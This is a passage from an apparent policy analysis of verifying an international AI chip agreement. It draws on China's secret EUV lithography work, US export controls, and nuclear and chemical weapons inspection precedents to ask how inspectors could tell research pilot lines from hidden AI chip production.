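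The careers of the people involved might have revealed more, but they were hard to follow because European privacy law limits how far ASML can track former employees, and people inside the laboratory used false names. The Dutch defence ministry told Reuters that the Netherlands was drafting rules that would require universities and other research bodies to screen staff before giving them access to sensitive technology. Screening can keep some people from gaining the relevant knowledge, but it won't show where those who already have it are working.

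The Shenzhen case is evidence that research sites can support a hidden fab. Both optics institutes are well-known public bodies that normally design mirrors and light sources, so an inspector could have visited them, checked every declaration and found nothing wrong. The secret was where their results went. The case offers no evidence of diversion at a declared research line, because nobody was passing off finished processors as experiments. The laboratory was also not a production fab registered as research, because its owners hid the whole site.

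A diversion could also happen faster. The first chips were planned for at least three years, and perhaps five, after the first EUV light, and the news broke early in that interval, so other governments had time to respond. An institute with a working line that set aside 800 wafers for AI processors might finish them within months, and a leak ten months later would then come too late to stop it.

### Claims and denials in 2026

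Later reporting has added little about the laboratory itself. In June 2026 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told ASML's managers that the government believed one of the company's EUV machines could be operating in China. ASML replied that it had never shipped an EUV machine, or any part specially designed for one, to China (Gore-Langton 2026, *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*). US officials made no evidence public. Some industry observers ridiculed the idea because an EUV machine weighs about 180 tonnes, travels by cargo plane and needs long installation and calibration (Liu 2026, *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality*).

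The suspicion may be a garbled version of the Shenzhen story, since that machine contains parts from ASML equipment, but this is only a guess. ASML could not prove that no machine was there, and the US government would not show why it thought there was one. A challenge inspection could have settled the matter only if the US government had been able to name a building.

China has become more open about its aims. Richard Yu, head of Huawei's consumer business, confirmed in October 2026 that the country was developing EUV lithography, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026). Yu gave no timetable and did not mention Shenzhen. That month a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed a prototype EUV light source whose components it said were 90 per cent Chinese, and promised a commercial version in three to five years.

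Jo (2026) reports in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* that the light source performs far below commercial requirements and that experts doubt China will have a viable EUV machine within ten years. Ahn Jin-ho, who works on EUV at Hanyang University in Seoul, thought the publicity might be meant to persuade Washington that its restrictions were pointless. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University pointed to pressure on state-funded projects to show results.

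Announcements like the one about the Zhejiang University machine may exaggerate what a laboratory can do, while the Shenzhen project hid what it had done. Funding is no more reliable as a guide to ability. CSIS reports an announced Chinese investment of $43 billion in EUV lithography but warns that such state funding produces many duplicate projects, some technically hopeless. An inspector relying on budgets and press releases could easily overestimate or underestimate China's abilities.

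### What a poor machine could still do

The experts whom Jo quotes judge the Chinese work by the standards of a commercial factory, which needs a fast machine that seldom breaks down. A secret producer could accept a much slower and less reliable one. At ASML's rated speed, one High-NA machine could print the 20 EUV layers assumed earlier on about 50,000 wafers a year, so a machine a hundred times slower would still print them on about 500. At 0.26 flaws per square centimetre, each wafer would yield about 50 working dies of 400 mm², enough for 25 of Huawei's Ascend 950 chips. The 500 wafers would give roughly 12,500 chips, or about 6,000 H100-equivalents.

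That calculation assumes that the slow machine prints accurately, but the Shenzhen prototype's optics may not be good enough for that at any speed. A state that only wanted processors at about 7 nm would not need an EUV machine, because immersion machines can already make them. EUV would matter more to a hidden fab making denser chips. The US House Select Committee on the CCP considers China still unable to make 5 nm chips at scale, and attributes this to the ban on EUV sales.

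China's immersion machines are closer to practical use. Shanghai Aishengna, the state company that started making them in 2026, is another example of a toolmaker operating quietly. Two state-owned shareholders set it up in August 2023 with a registered capital of 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion), according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). The company has no website and has published nothing about its operations. Reporters learned its name nearly three years after it was founded, from one person familiar with the work, and then traced its owners and address in company records.

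Aishengna shares that address with Yuliangsheng, a lithography start-up from which it has taken staff. The US government restricted exports to Yuliangsheng in December 2024. Such restrictions apply to a named company, so its engineers can continue their work at a company with a different name.

*China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that Huawei finances China's lithography suppliers and presses chipmakers to try the suppliers' machines. SMIC and Huawei were testing a Yuliangsheng machine that contained Zeiss lenses, although Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. The lenses' route into the machine matters for an agreement because ASML's sales records would not have led inspectors to it.

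China still makes few lithography machines. James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, compares its five a year with ASML's 130. JP Morgan analysts also cautioned, in a note quoted by the Straits Times, that a factory needs tools that stay accurate and reliable over thousands of wafers. But one of those machines would be enough for a pilot line and, like a Chinese electron-beam writer, would leave no export record abroad.

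### Chinese research bodies on the US Entity List

The US Entity List is a partial guide to the institutes involved in China's advanced chips. It names foreign organisations that may receive American goods only under a licence. Officials can list an organisation if they have reasonable cause, based on specific facts, to believe that it acts against US security or foreign policy interests, or that there is a significant risk of its doing so. A committee drawn from several government departments adds names by majority vote and removes them only by unanimous vote. A listing therefore records a suspicion that most of the committee found reasonable, which is much weaker evidence than an inspector's finding.

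The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* (2024) added 140 organisations to the list on 2 December 2024. For nine of them, the licence requirement also covers certain goods made outside the United States. Five of the nine appear from their names to be research bodies, and a sixth, SwaySure, develops memory chips. Five weeks later, the bureau's *Revisions to the Entity List* (2025) added the two optics institutes.

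| Organisation | Listed | Grounds that the US government gave |
|---|---|---|
| Institute of Microelectronics, Chinese Academy of Sciences | December 2024 | Supports advanced chips and military modernisation; works with listed organisations |
| Zhangjiang Laboratory | December 2024 | Helps develop or produce chips for military use; involved in advanced chips |
| Shanghai Integrated Circuit Equipment & Materials Industry Innovation Center | December 2024 | Same as Zhangjiang Laboratory |
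| Northern Integrated Circuit Technology Innovation Center (Beijing) | December 2024 | Acquired or sought US tools or parts that might support advanced production at listed organisations |
| SMIC Advanced Technology R&D (Shanghai) | December 2024 | Same as the Northern centre |
| SwaySure | December 2024 | Might help Huawei towards Chinese-made advanced chips |
| Changchun Institute of Optics, Fine Mechanics and Physics | January 2025 | Acquired or sought US goods for military modernisation |
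| Shanghai Institute of Optics and Fine Mechanics | January 2025 | Same as the Changchun institute |

The US government's reasons for listing the Northern centre and SMIC's research company come closest to describing support for a hidden fab. In both cases, it feared that a research body would obtain tools or parts and that a restricted factory would benefit. The notice cites a risk, not the transfer of any particular machine. The US government also knew about the factories and had already listed their owners.

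The notice for the Institute of Microelectronics refers to the "development or production" of advanced chips for military use. That wording could cover an institute that only designs transistors or one that delivers finished processors, and the parties to an AI chip agreement would need to know which. The notices also give no wafer sizes, nodes or capacities, so they lack the figures needed to estimate how many AI chips a listed institute could make.

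China also has defence-electronics institutes that manufacture chips. Several belong to China Electronics Technology Group, a state company, and are best known for radio-frequency chips for radar and communications, often made in materials such as gallium nitride. Like Sandia, they combine research with military production. Experience with such chips would help little in making AI processors, which are much larger and made of silicon at far finer nodes.

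The United States listed the optics institutes at about the time that, according to Reuters, the Shenzhen prototype began to work. Its stated reasons for listing the group of seven organisations that included them were military procurement, ties to work such as hypersonic weapons, and support for merging civilian and military technology, but not lithography. American officials may not have known about the prototype, or they may have known and chosen not to reveal that they knew. Governments under an agreement would also have to choose whether to reveal what they know, since publishing evidence of a secret site can expose the source who reported it.

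### Whether development counts as production

US export regulations define "production" and "development" separately. Development includes every stage before serial production, even pilot production, so work on a pilot line usually counts as development, however advanced the equipment.

One American rule requires a licence for goods that will help develop or produce chips at certain Chinese facilities. The Bureau of Industry and Security's December notice summarises these as facilities where production of advanced chips takes place. The rule therefore covers goods used to test a new recipe in an advanced production fab, as well as goods used to make chips for sale there. The same experiment seems to fall outside the rule at a separate research site that has never gone beyond pilot runs.

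Other controls partly fill the gap. No customer in China, including factories and universities, can buy an EUV machine, and an institute on the Entity List needs a licence for all goods under American jurisdiction, whatever it does with them. Officials can therefore restrict a research line by adding it to the list, but only if they know about it and agree to list it. An AI chip agreement that used the American definition of production would have the same gap, and would not cover pilot lines that could make thousands of chips a year.

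Production fabs also host some of the research that helps China replace foreign tools. The December notice lists seven companies for developing lithography technology jointly with advanced fabs that make military chips. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) reports that Chinese chipmakers often install a domestic machine next to a foreign one, run the same experiments on both, and use the foreign machine's results to calibrate the domestic one. The report also describes advanced production in or beside fabs declared for older nodes, but this is a separate problem because those sites were never presented as research facilities.

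American officials have trouble checking any of this on site. The House Select Committee on the CCP quotes a letter in which members of Congress complain that visits to see how buyers use American equipment need Chinese permission, can take weeks or months to arrange and are escorted. The committee wants tighter controls and chose its evidence to support them. Still, a delay of weeks would give an institute time to finish a batch of wafers and return the line to ordinary experiments.

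### imec and SMIC's research company

SMIC Advanced Technology R&D (Shanghai), one of the bodies in the table, began as a joint venture between SMIC, Huawei, the American chip designer Qualcomm and the Western research institute imec. The partners publicly announced it in June 2015, with SMIC holding the majority. Its first task was to help SMIC develop a 14 nm process, which it had not mastered.

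Nine years later, the US government listed the same company for acquiring or seeking tools that might help restricted factories. imec's role in founding the company is not evidence that imec knew of or approved any such purchases. But the case shows how a research partnership can become a security concern after the partners have shared their knowledge. If a register of research sites had existed in 2015, its entry for this company could have been accurate then but misleading by 2024.

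An agreement could require a new declaration whenever a research body changes its owners, partners or main customers, but it could do nothing about process knowledge that engineers had already taken elsewhere. Taiwan's ITRI transferred a whole process to UMC with 31 people, and a large joint programme trains at least that many.

### Self-sufficiency and secrecy

China wanted to make its own chips before the United States imposed export controls. CSIS traces this aim to a national science plan that had already named lithography as a strategic technology. The controls made the aim more urgent. In February 2025 Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told President Xi Jinping that recent breakthroughs had eased earlier worries about the controls, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. Ren claimed to lead a network of more than 2,000 companies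 that would make China over 70 per cent self-sufficient across the chip industry by 2028. The government hoped to have chips from the Shenzhen prototype in the same year.

Chinese leaders mostly explain the policy as a matter of independence. Xi told the Politburo in April 2025 that China should master the core technologies of AI and build hardware and software entirely under its own control. One of Reuters' sources said that China wanted the United States "100% kicked out" of its supply chains. Yu argued on commercial grounds that phones that run AI themselves need more powerful chips, which need better manufacturing processes. The House committee adds a military motive. Chinese officials would be unlikely to stress it, but it is hard to dismiss because the state has classified the programme.

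These aims also explain much of the secrecy. If the US government learns where a Chinese laboratory gets its parts, it can cut off the supplier, so the laboratory has good reason to hide its purchases even if it never intends to break a treaty. That reason would weaken if an agreement relaxed export controls in return for inspections, but the wish to protect military work and trade secrets would remain.

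There is plenty of evidence that Chinese organisations evade export controls. Buyers have used intermediaries to get lithography parts, a front customer to get processor dies from TSMC, and smugglers to get finished AI chips. These controls are foreign laws that bind exporters, and China never accepted them. Building an EUV machine in China broke no promise, regardless of how its builders got the parts. No agreement limiting AI chips has ever been in force, so there is no case of China breaking one.

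The record is therefore better evidence of China's ability to run a secret chip project than of its intention to break an agreement. A state-backed project can buy restricted parts through third parties, hire specialists abroad and keep thousands of people working for years before the public hears of it. Those suppliers and methods would still exist when an agreement began. But buying from a second-hand dealer in defiance of American law does not show whether the Chinese government would use the same suppliers and methods to hide work from inspectors it had agreed to admit.

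The Shenzhen laboratory could provide an early test of whether China's declarations are complete. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would restrict research into better ways of making AI chips, and under such a treaty China would presumably have to declare the laboratory's prototype. Other governments already know the prototype exists, so they would notice if China left it out.

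## Research sites in nuclear and chemical weapons control

Nuclear inspectors have judged research laboratories for decades, and their record suggests how inspectors under a chip agreement might fare. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, five states may keep nuclear weapons and the other parties promise not to acquire them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks compliance mainly by tracking nuclear material. A bomb needs either plutonium, which forms in uranium inside a reactor, or uranium enriched in the isotope uranium-235. Natural uranium contains 0.7 per cent uranium-235, and weapons generally use uranium enriched to about 90 per cent. Laboratories have peaceful reasons to handle both materials, much as chip institutes do to own the newest scanners.

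### South Korea's undeclared experiments

In August 2004 South Korea told the IAEA that scientists at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute in Daejeon had enriched uranium with lasers four years earlier. The method vaporises uranium metal and uses finely tuned light to separate the uranium-235. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004), the scientists started with 3.5 kg of natural uranium and obtained 200 milligrams of uranium enriched to 10 per cent on average and 77 per cent at most. About 14 people took part. The government said that only the institute's president had authorised the work, and that the government had learned of it two months before telling the IAEA.

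The experiments grew out of the institute's permitted work on lasers for separating isotopes of gadolinium, thallium and ytterbium, none of which counts as nuclear material. South Korea refused inspectors' requests to visit the laser centre in December 2002 and April 2003. They were not admitted until March 2004, a month after a new agreement had given them wider rights, and they could not take samples. South Korea kept denying that the laser programme had used nuclear material until it submitted its first declaration under the new agreement.

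Inspectors uncovered an older experiment through physical traces. In 1981 researchers put a small fuel assembly containing 2.5 kg of depleted uranium into a research reactor in Seoul. The following spring they dissolved it and tried to separate its roughly 0.7 grams of plutonium. South Korea's records still listed the assembly as in the reactor that May, and a later report described it as discarded and never irradiated. In November 1997 inspectors took samples from the shielded cells where the work had been done and found two particles of irradiated uranium with plutonium. The agency treated the result with caution because it had little experience with such sampling. South Korea admitted nothing when the agency raised the matter in 1999, but acknowledged the experiment in March 2004, after a second set of samples had confirmed the first.

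Inspectors never established how much uranium metal South Korea made in the 1980s. The country declared 154 kg, but it had dismantled the laboratories in 1994.

The agency's governing board called the failure to report these activities a "serious concern", according to a statement by the IAEA (2004). It also noted that the quantities were not significant and that nothing suggested the experiments had continued. It did not refer South Korea to the UN Security Council.

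In this case research was cover for learning whether a method worked. The team made far too little material for a weapon, but reaching 77 per cent showed that the method did work. If the government's account is true, the case also shows that an institute can put its country in breach of a treaty without the government knowing. The same could happen at a chip institute whose director wanted to try an experiment.

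### Iraq's work behind the berm at Tuwaitha

Iraq used the Tuwaitha research centre, south of Baghdad, to prepare for production elsewhere. Inspectors had visited the site for years before the 1991 Gulf War. A speaker in *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of conversations published by the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, recalls that inspectors had access to only four places there: two reactors, a fuel store and a very small pilot plant for making fuel. The site had hundreds of buildings, and every part of Iraq's weapons programme began there.

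After Israel bombed a reactor at Tuwaitha in 1981, Iraq built an earth bank more than 30 metres high around the complex. The bank protected against low-flying aircraft, but it also blocked inspectors' view of what lay behind it. Dimitri Perricos, who led the agency's team after the war, is quoted by the Washington Institute as saying inspectors had never been to the "new R&D area", where Iraq did most of its secret development work.

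Perricos's team had one aerial photograph of the site and much stronger rights, which the Security Council had imposed on Iraq after its defeat. According to a recollection given by PNNL, the team saw huge magnets, which the Iraqis said were for physics experiments on isotopes other than uranium. Colleagues had meanwhile photographed an undeclared plant at Tarmiya, which Iraq called a chemical works. A veteran of the wartime American bomb project sorted the pictures into two piles, one for a large hall that would enrich uranium to about 5 per cent and one for a smaller hall that would enrich it further. The equipment at Tarmiya matched what the team had seen at Tuwaitha.

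Iraq's explanation for the magnets was close to what South Korea's laser scientists could truthfully have said about most of their work. An inspector who saw only the research site would have had trouble telling the two cases apart, because it was the production plant that showed what the magnets were for.

Iraq used its Tuwaitha research centre mainly as cover for learning and built its production plants at sites it did not declare. Research sites would support a hidden fab in the same way. But after invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also began a crash programme to divert highly enriched uranium from Tuwaitha and make a bomb from it, even though inspectors were already checking that uranium. The plan failed because wartime bombing happened to destroy equipment it needed.

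### India's CIRUS reactor

In India, the research site itself produced the material for a nuclear explosive. Canada agreed in 1956 to supply a 40-megawatt research reactor, later called CIRUS, to the atomic research centre at Trombay, near Bombay. The United States supplied the heavy water it needed to run. India promised both countries that it would use them for peaceful purposes, but neither country obtained the right to send inspectors. The reactor started up in 1960, and Indian engineers built a plant on the same campus to separate plutonium from its spent fuel. India used that plutonium in its first nuclear test, in May 1974. It called the test a peaceful explosion and denied that it had broken its promise. Canada disagreed and cut off nuclear cooperation.

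Scientists used CIRUS for research and to make isotopes for decades, but the reactor could also produce roughly 9 kg of plutonium a year. The reactor experiment in Seoul had produced less than a gram. India had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and there were no inspectors at CIRUS, so the case cannot show whether inspections would have caught the diversion. It does show that a promise of peaceful use gives little assurance when nobody can check it and the parties have not agreed what "peaceful" means.

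### What inspectors found and missed

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker reviews how well nuclear inspections have worked. Seven states pursued nuclear weapons while they belonged to the treaty. None is known to have diverted enough material for a bomb from a site under full inspection, and none acquired a weapon while it was still a party. (North Korea announced its withdrawal first.)

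The inspections were much worse at finding undeclared sites. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret nuclear facilities that ordinary inspections missed. The negotiators who designed the system around declared sites had partly assumed that national intelligence agencies would find the others.

Baker counts four states in which the IAEA investigated what turned out to be secret facilities. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, intelligence tips were the main reason inspectors knew where to look, and in Iraq the inspectors had their post-war powers. The agency's routine procedures did not supply the main lead in any of the four. The tips were not always timely, and the one about Syria's reactor arrived after Israel had bombed it. Syria's past is still coming to light, and Al Majalla's *Inside Assad's nuclear secrets* mentions expert reports from August and September 2026 of tonnes of nuclear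 material found there.

Inspections of declared sites had a notable success in North Korea, where the first inspectors found that the country had processed more plutonium than it had reported. The plutonium came from a reactor that North Korea described as experimental, but the research label did not protect the site once inspectors could take measurements. Finding the violation did not end it, however, and North Korea went on to build weapons. Iran International's *Iran announces nuclear countermeasures after IAEA non-compliance resolution* reports that Iran responded to a later finding of non-compliance by announcing another enrichment site.

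Baker cautions that the public record leaves out any secret a state has kept successfully. Nearly all the known cases also date from before inspectors had wider powers, or come from states that had not accepted those powers.

For chips, this record suggests that inspectors would be more likely to detect diversion at a declared research line than support for a hidden fab, because they would at least know which site to inspect. But the comparison depends on chip inspectors being able to measure output as well as nuclear inspectors measure plutonium.

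### Declaring research that uses no nuclear material

The failure in Iraq led the agency's members to negotiate the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement whose model text they approved in 1997. Each state decides whether to adopt it. South Korea's took effect in February 2004, which is why inspectors were able to enter the laser centre that March.

The protocol covers research on producing or processing nuclear fuel even when no nuclear material is present. The IAEA's *Guidelines and Format for Preparation and Submission of Declarations* (2004) explains that engineers can develop a centrifuge for enriching uranium to an advanced stage without putting uranium in it. Inspectors who counted only material would not detect the centrifuge until it was nearly ready.

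The state has to give the location and a general description of each project, and update them every year. Basic science and research for medicine and agriculture are exempt. Under the guidelines, whether a project counts as basic depends on whether it would, if successful, have a direct application in the nuclear fuel cycle. For example, a state has to declare research that measures how fast a chemical reaction runs in order to design a plant for separating plutonium, but not similar chemistry for extracting a medical isotope. Feasibility studies and computer simulations may also have to be declared.

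The guidelines illustrate the rule with sample declarations from an imaginary country, Ruritania. The first is for a study of whether a university's laser method for separating stable isotopes could be adapted to enrich uranium. The agency published this example in May 2004, three months before South Korea admitted that it had actually done much the same thing. South Korea should already have reported its experiments under its older agreement, because they used uranium. The university's work on stable isotopes would probably have needed no declaration. The duty to declare begins when somebody studies the forbidden application, which may be long after the scientists have acquired most of the skills.

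Private research was the hardest part of negotiating the Model Additional Protocol. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck, 2010) traces how the wording changed. Germany objected that many bodies in science and industry did nuclear work without any state licence or guidance, so its government could not report on them reliably. Egypt and Slovakia wanted to drop reporting for all research that did not involve nuclear material. The negotiators eventually required full declarations only for research that a state funds, specifically authorises, controls or commissions. For private research, a state must make "every reasonable effort" to report it, and only in the most sensitive fields, such as enrichment and plutonium separation. Mexico warned that this wording might create loopholes, and the chairman replied that it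 implied a very serious effort.

Inspectors can ask to enter a laboratory away from any nuclear site only to settle a question about the state's declaration or an inconsistency in it. They cannot routinely check every item in the declaration.

The board said events in South Korea had shown the protocol's usefulness, and the laser experiments support this. But the protocol worked best in combination with other evidence. The plutonium particles came from samples inspectors had taken years before the protocol took effect there. A further undeclared experiment, on enriching uranium chemically, came to light because the agency asked about something it had found in public sources.

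### How treaties treat small quantities

Nuclear inspectors plan their work around the "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount of material that might be enough to make a bomb. It is 8 kg for plutonium. For uranium, it is 25 kg of uranium-235 if the enrichment is 20 per cent or more, and 75 kg if it is lower. Inspectors try to visit often enough that a state could not remove this much unnoticed between visits.

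Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, warns against treating the significant quantity as the minimum needed for a bomb, because it includes an allowance for material lost in processing. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium. If the IAEA did the same, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and Moore considers it chronically underfunded already. The IAEA's figure therefore reflects how much inspection states will fund, as well as physics.

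The duty to report covers even laboratory amounts of nuclear material. The significant quantity guides inspectors' effort and does not exempt smaller amounts. South Korea's 200 milligrams of uranium contained about 20 milligrams of uranium-235, nearly four million times less than the 75 kg that counts as a significant quantity at that enrichment, but South Korea still broke its agreement by not reporting the material.

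The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, gives laboratories an allowance. Its strictest rules apply to Schedule 1 chemicals, which include nerve agents such as sarin. States may make these only for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals or protection against chemical weapons. The Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* sets duties that vary with the amount.

| Place of production | Limit | Duties |
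|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes | Under 100 g a year | No declaration or inspection under these rules |
| Other facility that the state has approved | 10 kg a year | Declaration and inspection |
| The state's "single small-scale facility" | The national limit of 1 tonne | Declaration, inspection and limits on equipment |

The one-tonne limit applies to the whole country, both to what it holds at any time and to what it acquires in any year. The 100-gram exemption does not cover protective work, such as testing gas masks, which is the permitted purpose closest to military use.

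At the small-scale facility, the convention limits equipment as well as output. No reaction vessel may hold more than 100 litres, the larger vessels together may hold no more than 500, and the operator may not set up the production lines to run continuously. Inspectors can check a tank's size in an afternoon, but they have to trust records to check a year's output. The state also has to give 180 days' notice before it opens a new declared facility or changes an existing one, and it has to forecast the next year's production every year, so a sudden change of purpose would contradict its own filings.

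Because the exemption applies to each facility separately, a state could exploit it by spreading production over many laboratories that inspectors never visit. The national ceiling would still apply, but nobody would measure what those laboratories made.

### How far the comparison holds for chips

The particles in Seoul revealed an experiment 15 years after it took place, but chip inspectors would have no similar evidence. Chips emit no radiation, and once a batch of wafers has left the building, the machines look the same whatever they printed. Baker also sees no obvious equivalent of environmental sampling for AI. Inspectors would have to catch production as it happened or reconstruct it from records. Delay would also matter more. More than six years passed between the discovery of the first particles and South Korea's admission, and a pilot line could make a batch of AI processors in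 far less time.

Nuclear accounting also relies on material that inspectors can weigh, and eight kilograms of plutonium is the same substance whether its owner wants electricity or a bomb. Inspectors who counted wafers could not tell from the count alone what was on them.

A small number of chips is harmless, whereas a hundred grams of nerve agent could kill a great many people. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. A chip agreement could therefore give laboratories a looser exemption than the Chemical Weapons Convention does, whatever the threshold in wafers. But chips accumulate. A laboratory that made 100 H100-equivalents a year would have 1,000 after a decade if they all still worked, and by the draft treaty's arithmetic these could finish a forbidden training run in about 12 days. So the agreement would need to limit total holdings as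 well as yearly production, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does.

A "significant quantity" of chips would also have to shrink as training became more efficient. The agency can keep using its significant quantities for nuclear material, which date from 1980, because the physics of a bomb does not change from year to year. Each reduction in the chip threshold would mean more inspections and a new argument about who pays for them, the same difficulty that Moore describes for plutonium.

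A university cleanroom with an electron-beam writer resembles the laser laboratory in Daejeon, where scientists could learn but not produce in quantity. A pilot line is closer to the CIRUS reactor, because the machines used for research can also make the finished product. An exemption written for university cleanrooms could do real damage if it also covered pilot lines.

Baker points out that the supply chain for advanced chips is far more concentrated than the one for uranium, which helps chip inspectors. Sales records could therefore partly make up for the missing physical traces, at least until China makes more of its own machines.

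In both nuclear research and chipmaking, knowledge from permitted work can be used in prohibited work. South Korea shut down its uranium experiments but lawfully continued separating stable isotopes with some of the same equipment. The IAEA noted that this work included developing lasers that could be suitable for enriching uranium. Similarly, a chip agreement could stop an institute from making processors while its engineers kept improving the etching and deposition steps that a hidden fab would need.

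The Additional Protocol makes states declare the research, a requirement that would be harder to apply to chips. Few laboratories have any reason to study uranium enrichment, so inspectors learn something from each declaration. Thousands of groups study how to make better transistors, and most pilot-line work would have to be declared under the guidelines' test for basic research. Companies also do much of this work themselves, and the protocol requires the least of governments for private research. The distinction between private and state research would matter less for a project like the one in Shenzhen, where Huawei, though a company, was working on the state's behalf. Under the protocol's wording, that is enough to require a full declaration.

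## How inspectors could tell research from production

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has an article on monitoring AI chip production that does not mention research fabs or pilot lines. It covers facilities "producing or potentially producing AI chips" and leaves the exact definition to an annex. The word "potentially" could cover a pilot line that has tools for 7 nm but has never made an AI processor. An annex limited to companies that sell AI chips would exclude every such line. If the annex instead covered any site with equipment on the draft's broad list, which includes deposition, etching and measurement machines, it would include most university cleanrooms.

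Another clause in the article would need an exception for research. When a monitored factory closes or changes its purpose, inspectors oversee the change, and monitoring then ends. That makes sense for a fab that becomes a warehouse, but a fab that became a research centre and kept its scanners would no longer be monitored even though it could still make AI chips.

### What the proposals cover

Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* lists detailed checks as an illustration, not a policy proposal. To catch a fab that under-reports its output, inspectors could fit instruments to its machines or power supply, monitor its purchases and watch its gates for unreported chips. To find undeclared machines at a known fab, they could compare the building with its declared plans, search it and watch for incoming machine parts. To find undeclared fabs, Baker relies on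 national technical means, suppliers' sales records and challenge inspections.

These checks suit a factory, where the number of wafers is a good guide to the number of chips. The operators of a research line can divert wafers and still report the wafer count honestly, as in the earlier example of 40 AI wafers among 500. Instrument readings and purchases would both match that count. Only monitoring the gates might reveal the chips, and only if inspectors could tell what was in the boxes.

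Estimates also differ on how soon fab inspections could begin. Scher and Thiergart rate them highly feasible within a year, with inspectors, cameras, staff interviews and stock audits. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, which Scher co-wrote, rates their feasibility as only medium, meaning they would still take significant effort to put into practice. Neither rating distinguishes research lines from factories. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight sets of proposals and found fab inspections in three and some form of production tracking in six.

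Koopmanschap and Barten rule out covert fabs today because of the size and complexity of building one. This argument applies only in part to an existing pilot line, which already has its building, power supply and machines, though the institute still needs a working process. It hardly applies if the government can supply a process from a production fab.

They also expect their argument to weaken as developers need fewer chips for a violation, since a smaller fab would then be enough. Even then, they argue, a covert fab would be easier to find than a hidden data centre. But inspectors already know where a declared pilot line is, so they would instead need to find out what it prints.

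Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, argues that governments can track new AI chips fairly easily as long as only a few fabs make them. A new way of making chips without huge factories would change that, but Barnett considers it unlikely soon because new manufacturing processes have taken decades to mature. A pilot line could make a small number of chips with existing methods, so each line capable of this is another site inspectors have to watch.

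A complete halt to AI chip production would be simpler to check, and *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* argues that rival states could easily verify one. Satellite images and electricity use can show that a fab has shut down. They would help little at a research line that was allowed to keep running, because it would use about the same power whatever it made.

### Signs of production

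Inspectors at a research line would have to look for changes in how the line operates. Each of the signs below also has an innocent explanation.

| Sign of production | Access needed | Innocent activity that looks the same |
|---|---|---|
| More full-flow wafers, fewer short-loop ones | The line's records, or counters on its machines | Proving a whole process before a factory adopts it |
| One mask set used for many batches | The mask store and scanner logs | Repeated runs of a standard test chip |
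| Recipes that stay the same for months | Process records | Running a baseline or studying yield |
| Larger purchases of wafers and chemicals | Suppliers' sales records | New projects or spoiled batches |
| Orders for HBM | Memory makers' sales records | Research into packaging |
| Packaged chips leaving the site | Gates and loading bays | Prototypes for customers |

Full-flow wafers take about four times as much machine time as short-loop ones, so a busy line that runs more of them has to give up other work. Suppose Albany's line ran 4,000 full-flow and 24,000 short-loop wafers a year, which would fill its stated capacity. An extra 1,000 full-flow wafers would displace 4,000 short-loop ones, and inspectors should notice that. An extra 100 would displace only 400, which inspectors could mistake for a slow month. If the operator made AI processors on wafers it would otherwise have used for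 full-flow experiments, the ratio of full-flow to short-loop wafers would not change.

The same arithmetic makes purchases misleading. In the larger example, the line would buy 3,000 fewer blank wafers a year after switching to production. Its chemical use might hardly change, because its machines were already busy. Scher and Thiergart are also unsure whether the raw materials are specific enough to AI to be worth tracking. Purchases would be better evidence of a hidden fab, which has no declared work to explain its supplies.

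Masks look more promising, because a site that prints with scanners cannot make an AI processor without a full set of them. A set contains a few dozen masks, which change only if the design does. Inspectors could photograph each mask when it arrived, keep it in a sealed store and check the scanner's log for any they had not seen. They would also need their own counter on the scanner, in case the operator altered the log. If the institute made its own masks, inspectors would need access to the mask writer too.

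Research lines print the same test chip repeatedly, so repetition is weak evidence of production unless inspectors also check the pattern being printed. A test chip is typically a patchwork of small measurement structures, while an AI processor is one large design with many identical cores. If a line prints a test chip with steady recipes, it is probably running its baseline process. If it prints a large processor with the same recipes for months, while someone orders memory to go with it, research is an unlikely explanation.

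Chip design could provide an earlier warning. Scher (2026) suggests in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* working with the companies that sell chip design software to ensure that only legitimate organisations use it, and only for permitted work. Designers also need a process design kit for the particular fab, so inspectors could ask a pilot line's operators who had received its kit. But if the institute had copied a foundry's process, it might be able to use the foundry's existing chip design, and there would be no new design work to detect.

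Inspectors could monitor orders for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) without entering the institute. At 0.26 flaws per square centimetre, 1,000 wafers would yield about 25,000 of Huawei's two-die chips, which would need 100,000 memory stacks. A packaging experiment would use far fewer. Inspectors would miss production that used stockpiled memory or the slower kind that some of Huawei's chips use.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 is a precedent for checking what leaves a site. Scher and colleagues describe how inspectors at former missile factories could weigh, and sometimes X-ray, any vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile. Wafers would be harder to check, because a thousand would fit in a van and pilot lines regularly send wafers to partners. Scher and colleagues accept that it is hard to tell what a chip does from its outward appearance, but they expect inspectors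 to recognise today's AI chips by their large HBM capacity and their circuits for multiplying matrices. An institute without a packaging line would send out its wafers before any HBM was attached, so inspectors would have to examine the circuits.

### Checking batches at random

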